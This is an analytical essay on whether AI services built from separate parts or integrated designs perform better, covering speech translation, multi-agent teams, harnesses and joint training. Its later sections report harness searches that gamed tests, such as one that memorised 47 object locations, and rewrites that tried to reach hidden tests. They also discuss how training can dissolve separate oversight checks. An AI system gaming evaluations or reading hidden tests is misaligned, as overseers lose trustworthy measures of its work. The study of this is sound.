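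IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, runs shared tests of systems entered by research groups. Papi and colleagues report that pipelines also outperformed direct systems there in 2024 and 2025, across several language pairs and sound conditions. One group chose a pipeline for its 2026 entry because of these results, and also hoped to learn which parts would be best for building a SpeechLLM later (*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, 2026).

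The winning pipelines are more elaborate than one recogniser and one translator. *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model merges the transcripts from several recognisers, taking the whole document into account. If one recogniser outputs "desert" and another "dessert", the merging model can use the rest of the document to choose between them. The system then translates the text and refines the translation in a further step. This design reduced the information lost between recognition and translation without training all the parts together.

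Joint training can improve a system even when its parts stay much the same. *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (2020) connected a speech recogniser to a translator and trained them as one system. On an English–German test, the ordinary pipeline scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The jointly trained version scored 28.1, and a model that translated speech directly scored 21.6. When the connected networks passed on a single chosen word, as an ordinary pipeline does, they gave exactly the pipeline's results.

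The translator scored 31.7 when it worked from text instead of the recogniser's output, so the recogniser's mistakes lowered its score by about 4.4 points. Joint training improved the links between the two parts and recovered 0.8 of those points, but a better recogniser could have recovered more.

SpeechLLMs are, in one sense, assemblies too. A typical one joins a speech encoder, often taken from a model such as Whisper, to an existing language model through an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Much of its knowledge comes from parts that other people trained separately. The main change from a pipeline is that the link between the parts carries lists of numbers instead of a transcript. This is close to an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, but so far SpeechLLMs have performed roughly as well as pipelines.

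### One agent or a team?

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to the results. Developers can give the whole task to one agent or divide it among several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same instructions and tools for each.

In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The researchers ran these designs on six sets of tasks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 260 combinations in all.

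The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| **Computer commands** | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| **Software repairs** | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
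| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Dividing the work made a large difference on some tasks, even though the average change over all the tasks and teams was −0.3%. It nearly doubled success on one task and cut it by more than two-thirds on another.

Kim and colleagues examined records of the work to find out why. To analyse a merger, one agent could read company filings, a second could follow regulation and news, and a third could consider the effect on operations, all at the same time. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less material.

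The Minecraft tasks required agents to make objects from materials. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting agent therefore did anything useful, while the others used up the budget on messages.

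A team also has to compress what each agent knows into messages, which is the pipeline's problem again. A single agent keeps everything in one record (at least until the record gets too long). Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning, so the teams had less left for each step. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. (The paper elsewhere puts the teams' use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, at 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's, so it is unclear how equal the budgets really were.)

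Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and computer-command tests, but it is less certain than they suggest. They call it their most robust finding because one statistical estimate passes a stricter test, but that estimate shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The estimate for the rule itself, that a strong single agent reduces the benefit of adding more, weakens under the same test, to what they call a directional pattern.

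According to the paper's summary, independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. A coordinator that checks results does seem to help, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

These experiments also test something narrower than Drexler's services. The agents in each team shared the same general abilities and differed mainly in their instructions; nobody had trained one on company filings and another on regulation. The study therefore measures the effects of dividing information and work among agents, without the specialisation that services are supposed to provide. The researchers did try 13 mixed teams on web research, but these combined stronger and weaker general models rather than specialists. Centralised mixed teams scored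 12.6 percentage points below teams made only of the strong model, and decentralised mixed teams scored about 2 points above them.

The best number of agents depends on what one measures. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams built on one of Google's smaller models did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that agents building web applications use the fewest tokens each when there are about eight of them. Beyond that, coordination takes more tokens than adding agents saves. This result is mainly about token use rather than the quality of the applications.

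### How teams of agents fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied failures directly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Their dataset covers 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and they sort the failures into 14 types. Some come from the system's design, such as an unclear role for an agent. In others, the agents misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting aims. The rest are failures of checking, such as stopping before any agent has verified the answer.

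*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues arguing that better models won't remove all of these failures and that a team must also be well organised. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered 150 tasks, the researchers refined the agents' roles and the way the system directed them, but found these changes insufficient.

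Systems assembled from separate parts sometimes fail because of the interface between the parts. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a software library for multi-agent systems, examines an unusually bad case in which a fairly small model had to recruit a team of agents by producing a list in a set format. On a mathematics test, badly formatted output caused 57% of the system's failures, and wrong answers caused the rest. A stronger model would presumably make fewer formatting mistakes.

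Other failures are harder to see because every message looks correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities in sequence. In one case, the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's views until they dropped a correct minority opinion. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports a classification of what can go wrong when one agent hands work to another. The information may be incomplete or corrupted, a reference may change meaning on the way, or the receiving agent may be unable to do what the message requires.

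A catalogue of failures can't show that teams are worse than single agents. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early, and these studies include little about successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) states that it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The catalogues are more useful for showing where failures occur. Some arise between agents, so developers who tested each agent alone would not find them.

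### The same model with different links

A September 2026 result separates the quality of a model from the effect of its harness, the software that connects it to its task by supplying context, memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to discover the rules by playing.

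With the Standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for Astra. It preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces older material in long conversations with a summary. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

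Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the two harnesses at the same settings and lists the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
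| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at maximum reasoning effort, slightly less than the headline scores imply, and much wider at lower settings. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

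OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a harness could matter this much, using the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a larger effect in percentage points.

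This fits the definition of an architectural change fairly well, because the model stayed the same while its link to its own earlier work changed. One could object that compaction is a new component. Because the Provider Adapter adds both features at once, ARC Prize's scores don't show how much each contributed.

The two features also suit OpenAI's models in particular. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, and the Standard harness removed that reasoning. A model trained to rely on short notes might lose much less.

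Better models mattered too. Some reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so changing the model added about 55 points. Changing the harness then added 36 more at the same setting. These numbers can't show which change mattered more, because Astra was close to the maximum score after the second one.

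Both harnesses used one model, so the gap doesn't show that one large model beats a group of services. ARC Prize chose a plain harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and OpenAI already used both features in its own products, so the gap also doesn't show that everybody had overlooked a better design. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and last long enough for memory to matter. Preserving the model's reasoning would probably add little on a task that takes only two or three steps.

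ARC Prize also tested Astra when it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols. Even a single general model may therefore divide a problem into separate parts when it can build them easily and change them as it learns.

### When each approach wins

Which design does better depends heavily on the amount and kind of training data. *GigaST* (2022), which introduced a collection of translated speech, compared pipelines and direct systems trained on the same data, and the direct systems translated better. When the pipeline's translator was also trained on a much larger body of translated text, the pipeline won by about 2 BLEU points. Recordings with matching translations are scarce, whereas translated text is plentiful, so a pipeline can use data that a direct system can't. A driving company has less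 of this problem because its cars record both what the sensors detect and what the car does on every mile.

This supports Shah's view that the better design depends on data, but the choice is less stark than it was when he wrote. A SpeechLLM's developers start with a language model already trained on text and a speech encoder already trained on sound. They then need enough translated speech to train the link between the two, which is far less than they would need to train everything from scratch. Where good parts already exist, joining them and training them further together may be the way to get an integrated system that needs the least new data.

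How well a team of agents performs depends more on the structure of the task than on its difficulty. Kim and colleagues rated financial analysis and Minecraft planning as almost equally complex, yet teams did very well on financial analysis and badly on Minecraft planning. Dividing the work helps when agents can gather information in parallel and a coordinator can combine their short reports, but a single agent does better when each step depends on the details of the one before.

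Separate parts also have advantages that an average score doesn't measure. If a rare mistake can kill someone, an independent check may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve ordinary performance, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same mistakes as the main system. A pipeline is also easier to update. When a better recogniser comes out, the pipeline's developers can connect it to the same translator and test the result, while the developers of a jointly trained system may have to retrain it. If one part is improving quickly, the pipeline may stay ahead for that reason alone.

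## Would an economy of AI services overlook a better integrated design?

Kasper's engineers failed to see what was new about Canon's aligner, but chip makers still got a better machine because Canon sold them one. An economy of AI services could work the same way. The companies behind existing services might miss a redesign that joins several services into one system, but the economy as a whole would still get it if another developer found it and sold it.

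The aligner industry supports only the claim about established suppliers. Some firm brought each new kind of machine to market, but this doesn't prove that markets find every good design, since a machine that nobody built would have left no sales figures.

### Do AI services have anything like a firm's habits?

Any company that builds AI services may have Kasper's problem in its original form. But to extend Henderson and Clark's explanation to a market of separate services, we have to find something between the services that has the same effect as a firm's channels, filters and strategies.

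| In one firm | Between AI services | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Channels:** who talks to whom | Protocols that set what services can exchange | The rules are public, but their effect on new designs is conjecture |
| **Filters:** what people treat as worth noticing | Benchmark scores and logs for each service | One experiment with an AI designer, not with a market |
| **Strategies:** what people try first | Standard workflows | One documented case in a research system |

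Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The application that runs the model, called the host, connects to servers that each offer something such as a calendar or a database. Under the protocol's 2025 specification, the full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to view the contents of other servers.

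Suppose a travel assistant uses one server to book flights and another to book hotels. A traveller on a late flight needs a hotel with a night porter, but neither server has data on both flights and porters. Only the host's developer can discover the connection. The rule protects privacy, but it also means that information goes only where somebody expected it to be useful, much as it did through the fan maker's meetings.

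A protocol is easier to question than a habit because it is written down. Anyone can read this one, and its maintainers have revised it several times. But it mostly defines the form of a message, not what the message should mention. For example, it doesn't specify that a flight server should warn about late arrivals, so the most useful knowledge about the links may still be unwritten.

The evidence on filters comes from an AI system that designs harnesses, the programs that surround a language model. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), Lee, Nair and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness for a model that sorted texts into categories. When the agent could see only its earlier programs and their scores, the median program it wrote was 34.6% accurate. Adding written summaries of the results barely helped (34.9%). When the agent could also read full records of each run, the median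 rose to 50.0%, higher than the best program scored under either other condition. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also reports that detailed evidence of failures led to better designs than heavily summarised records did.

Like the agent that saw only scores, a supplier that sees only the scores for its own service can tell that something went wrong but not where. A buyer could share the full records with its suppliers, though those records may contain private data or reveal how a rival's service works.

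*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that missed a useful link between its two searches. The system searched twice before answering questions that require facts from several articles. In the standard version, the second search only restated the question. When asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, this version never found the article about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. An optimised version, with the same model and search engine, used the second search to look up a name found in the first. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

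The standard version was a published research program, not the product of a company with years of experience and customers to keep. So the case shows that a routine workflow can hide a better arrangement, but not that a supplier would stick to the routine. Developers have also been building such systems for only a few years, so they have had less time to form habits than the aligner makers had.

### Why the search for a better design should be cheaper

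A developer who suspects that two AI services would work better as one can often build and test a rough version before anyone has to reorganise a company. A typical run of Meta-Harness tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours, whereas Perkin-Elmer took seven years to get from its Air Force contract to its first scanner sale.

General models make such trials even easier. If the same model drafts contracts in one service and checks them in another, a developer can combine the two roles by rewriting the instructions. GCA could not turn its lens designers into experts on the whole machine so quickly. Developers can also retrain a model when its role changes.

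A computer can search for a better design without anyone having to suspect a particular one first. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A "meta agent" (GPT-4) wrote programs that used a cheaper model to answer questions. It tested each program, saved it with its score in an archive, and consulted the archive before writing the next one. After 30 rounds, the best program for mathematics problems was 53.4% accurate, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven designs by people. The best program for reading comprehension scored 79.4 out of 100, compared with 65.8 for the best design by people. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only 3 points, about equal to the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the cheaper model didn't know enough science for any design to help much.

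### Do these searches redraw the parts?

Most earlier methods improved the wording of a model's instructions and left the rest of the system alone. The search by Hu and colleagues could add, remove or invent steps and connect them in any way the programming language allowed. In one run, it gradually developed a group of simulated experts who criticised each answer from different points of view. But it could not change the language model itself. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) mentions two systems with more restricted searches, AgentSquare and Archon, which recombine separate modules.

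Later searches can rewrite more of the program but usually still leave the model unchanged. Meta-Harness can change how a system stores information, what it retrieves and what it shows the model. *HarnessFlow* (2026) also searches over complete programs instead of a preset list of components. Both can find an architectural innovation, but they can't merge two trained models into one because they don't change the models themselves. Similarly, a fan maker that couldn't change its motors could discover the portable fan only if somebody already sold a light motor.

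The measured gains are sometimes large. On three text-classification tasks, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected was 48.6% accurate, compared with 40.9% for the best design by people, and it gave the model less than a quarter as much text to read. Another harness, which looked up solved problems for the model to imitate, raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by 4.7 points on average across five models. (The paper calls all five models "held-out", but the researchers used one of them to choose the harness.)

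Some researchers have begun to change the model and its harness together. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoHARL* that if a harness rejects a valid command from the model, further training may teach the model to avoid that command but does not fix the harness. In their system, Claude Opus 4.7 reads records of a smaller model's attempts at software repairs and writes new versions of the harness. The smaller model trains with up to eight versions at once.

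| | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| **Trained model** | 20.3% | 27.6% |

A better harness alone added 3.9 points and training alone added 3.0. If the two gains had added up, the combination would have scored 24.2%. It scored 27.6%, so about 3.4 points came from changing both together. This is a mild version of the portable fan example. Each change helped by itself, so separate suppliers would not have rejected either, but they would have stopped short of the best result. The extra 3.4 points are only about 11 of 330 attempts, and another run could easily give a different figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of software tasks, the same calculation gives an extra 2.2 points.

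Even in this search, the harness writer could not change the format of the model's commands or the interface through which the training program runs each harness. *Co-Harness* (2026) explains that searching over everything at once is impractical because testing a harness means running whole tasks, most of which give little information about what to change, and because every change to the model alters which changes to the harness would be worthwhile. It therefore alternates between improving the harness with the model fixed and improving the model with the harness fixed.

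Taking turns in this way can miss two changes that are harmful separately but useful together, which was also the fan makers' weakness. When Chen and colleagues took turns with a single harness, the system solved 21 of 110 tasks, compared with 22 when they trained with the original harness and 28 when they kept several harnesses in use. They suspect that replacing the only harness disrupts the model's learning. Several harnesses may also help by giving the search more than one starting point, as several entrants do.

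### How much of the improvement survives a fair test?

A harness can score higher because it lets the model try more often. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a search for better harnesses with repeated sampling, giving each method five rounds. On 89 computer tasks, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness. They averaged 67.4% after harness search, and 72.3% when each model sampled five answers and chose among them. When both methods could use the tasks' own tests to check answers, search reached 69.7% and repeated sampling 82.0%.

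Search did much better on long games. Redesigning the harness for each game beat repeated refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games where GPT-6 Astra's score depended so heavily on its harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method suits such games because they are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback. Five rounds is also a short search for Meta-Harness, which usually runs for 20.

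*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a gain in a system's score into three parts. Suppose a search raises the score from 40 to 70. With as much computing power as the new harness uses, the original harness scores 50, so 10 points came from the extra computing power. With any tricks that exploit quirks of the test disabled, the new harness scores 58, so the tricks were worth 12 points. The remaining 8 points are the most that better design could have contributed.

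In the 21 cases where search clearly raised the score, tricks accounted for 54% of the gain on average and computing power for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for better design. In the most extreme case, a model had to find and move objects in a simulated household. The search turned a 66-line harness into a 503-line one that solved every practice task without calling the language model. The new harness relied on a list of 47 objects and the places where the simulation usually put them. The search did change the product's parts by removing the most important one, the language model, but nobody would want to buy a product that relies on such a list.

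The software repair results looked more reliable, and Ding and colleagues detected little trickery in most cases. But in two of those cases, the new harness did worse than the original on fresh tasks, even though the researchers had found no tricks or extra computing power to explain its earlier gain.

A better harness may also make a system more dependable without extending what it can do. In the study by Kim, Seo and colleagues, a small model with an optimised harness beat a model six times its size at predicting criminal charges, by 16 percentage points on the first attempt. But with 64 attempts at each case, the larger model solved 60% of cases at least once and the smaller one 56%. On the hardest multi-article questions, no optimised harness enabled the small model to match a larger model in its ordinary harness. A buyer with hard tasks might therefore gain more from a better model than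 from a better harness.

A search for better designs also has to save more than it costs. El and colleagues found that automated design lowered the cost per correct answer on only two of four sets of questions, and then only after about 15,000 questions. They also found that a meta agent did worse when it consulted all its earlier designs than when it ignored them. Experience itself was not the problem, so the resemblance to an experienced firm is faint. A meta agent that consulted only its best earlier designs did about as well as one that ignored them.

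These results come from the early years of the method, and the designers improve as models do. For now, automated search makes it much less work to try new links around a given model, but it helps less with a design that requires different models. A firm that trusts the reported gains without testing them on fresh tasks may also adopt a worse system.

### What separate suppliers can't easily try

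The host's developer sees all the links in a travel assistant, but it may have no control over the services they connect. In many products, nobody both sees all the links and controls the services. A hotel service with a thousand customers has little reason to study how one customer's flight service affects it.

Joint training is even harder to arrange, because a developer needs access to the internal numbers of both models. A company that sells only its model's answers doesn't give customers that access, though it may offer to do some training for them. The smaller model in the CoHARL experiment was a Qwen model whose internal numbers anyone can download. Claude acted as an engineer rather than as part of the system, so the researchers needed only its answers.

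Two suppliers could agree to train their models together, but each would have to reveal something to the other. Suppose one has a million customer conversations and the other has a better model. Unlike the fan makers, who knew the gain and only had to agree on how to divide it, these suppliers can't value the combination without testing it, and the test may give away what each is selling.

Departing from a common standard costs money, which small firms take longer to recover. Suppose a richer link between a model and its tools would make an assistant worth $20 more a year to each customer, but the developer would have to rebuild 50 connectors at $10,000 each, or $500,000 in total. A developer with 25,000 customers would recover that in a year, while one with 1,000 customers would need 25 years. A successful standard therefore discourages small entrants from trying designs that don't fit it,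 even if large firms can afford to.

### Who would sell the integrated design?

Model developers have the best access to what an integrated system needs. They own the trained models, and they now build harnesses and finished products too. Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI has written about the harness for its coding agent, Codex, and designed special memory features for Astra.

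Anthropic owns Claude Opus 4.6 but has not built the best harness for it. Lee and colleagues list results for ten harnesses for the model on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code passed 58.0% of the tasks. The eight harnesses other teams built by hand passed between 62.9% and 81.8%, and the one Meta-Harness found passed 76.4%. Outsiders got better results from Anthropic's model by rearranging the links around it.

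This looks like the aligner story, but the comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic. Several teams were competing on this benchmark, and Meta-Harness's final test used the same 89 tasks as its search. Claude Code has to serve ordinary users, who want more than a high benchmark score. Lee and colleagues also could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its published code. Still, anyone who can pay for a model's answers can look for a better harness, so the economy is unlikely to overlook a good one for long.

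But if a better integrated design requires joint training, an entrant with a weaker model could discover it and still lose to a supplier with a better component, a problem GCA also had with Nikon's lenses. CoHARL tested joint training on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its small model passed 26.6% of the tasks with a standard harness, Terminus-2, and 36.8% after joint training, in which the harness was improved along with the model. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 62.9% with Terminus-2 and no joint training. The two studies ran their tests differently, but the gap between the models is far larger than the gain from joint training.

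If so, only a few companies could sell a jointly trained system that beats the best separate services, and the economy could overlook such a design if all of them did. These companies share researchers, benchmarks and a belief in large general models, which might act as a common filter, as the forecasts about optical lithography did. But they also compete hard, and any one of them could try the design without the others' agreement. An outsider with a promising idea might have to sell it to one of them. It would also depend on them for its main component, and a supplier can become a rival, as GCA's supplier Nikon did.

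Model developers could also miss a good design that uses less of what they sell. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* describes using automated search to make small models do work that would otherwise need large ones, and the saving given in its title is 90%. A company that makes its money from a large model has less reason to look for that saving than its customers do. So these firms may be more likely to overlook a cheap assembly of small parts than an expensive integrated system, and the reverse may be true of small suppliers.

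### What would happen to the safety boundaries?

Drexler argues that end-to-end training is compatible with his model, because a system that developers train as a whole can still perform one bounded service. If a company merged a chain of ten services into one system, customers would still see a single service with a definite task. But the merged system might lack all nine of the places between services where somebody could have read a message, tested a part or inserted a check.

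These places can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes the boundary between harness and model as "porous", because training can absorb into the model a behaviour that the harness originally supplied. Suppose a harness makes a coding agent run its tests before it submits any work, and keeps the results. A model trained with this harness may learn to run the tests unprompted. If the developer then deletes the rule to save time, the agent will usually still run the tests, but nothing will require it to, and there will be no separate record when it doesn't.

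The studies of harness search show that we would lose the ability to inspect and disable individual parts. Ding and colleagues could find the list of 47 objects because it was in a program that people and AI reviewers could read, and they could measure its effect by disabling it. Lee and colleagues also cite this as an advantage of searching over code. If training had put the list into a model's internal numbers, a reviewer would have had much more trouble finding it, let alone removing it without affecting anything else.

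Joint training can also weaken the separation between a system and its tests. A rewritten harness could raise its score by showing the model the hidden tests for a task, so Chen and colleagues added a check to reject such rewrites. They inspected five accepted harnesses and found no access to hidden tests, and in a separate trial the check rejected all six proposals to gain access. These results are reassuring, but only about one small experiment, and the safeguard worked because the researchers decided in advance that the search could not change the separation between the model and the hidden tests.

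Whether the other boundaries survive depends on who wants them and how much performance those people would give up to keep them. Developers might keep distinct parts but train them together, as Waymo does. This sacrifices little or no performance, so it may last even if no one insists on it. But a developer that keeps a part separate only for convenience will merge it as soon as the merged version performs noticeably better. Training the parts together also leaves little that people can read in what passes between them.

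Buyers who want to be able to switch suppliers have a stronger reason to resist integration. Based on CoHARL's results, a customer that insists on an unmodified model with an improved harness would get 212 of every 1,000 software tasks solved, compared with 276 under joint training. If each solved task is worth $10, that choice costs $640 per 1,000 tasks. The customer should accept the cost if being able to switch saves it more, for instance by forcing suppliers to cut their prices. In speech translation, the customer would give up almost nothing, because pipelines still match the best integrated systems. But these customers protect the interfaces they need for switching, which may not be the ones a safety tester would choose.

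Separation could survive the largest added cost if the law required it, because all competitors would have to pay that cost. Suppose an integrated system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks and each mistake does $100,000 of damage, an expected $10 a task. A separate checking service that stops half the mistakes is worth $5 a task. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on people other than the buyer, the check is worth only 50 cents to the buyer, who will abandon it for any integrated design that saves more than that. A rule requiring the check could be justified at a cost of up to $5 a task. If the checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the main system and stops only a tenth of them, that limit falls to $1.

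Such a rule could prevent architectural innovation if it named the parts that every system must contain. A law written in 2019 might have required separate modules for speech recognition and translation, which would have outlawed the integrated systems that now do both jobs well. Regulators could instead require that an independent party be able to test a system's decisions before they take effect, and let the developer choose the parts. This requirement would still rule out some integrated designs, perhaps including the best-performing ones, but people could weigh that loss against the value of independent testing.
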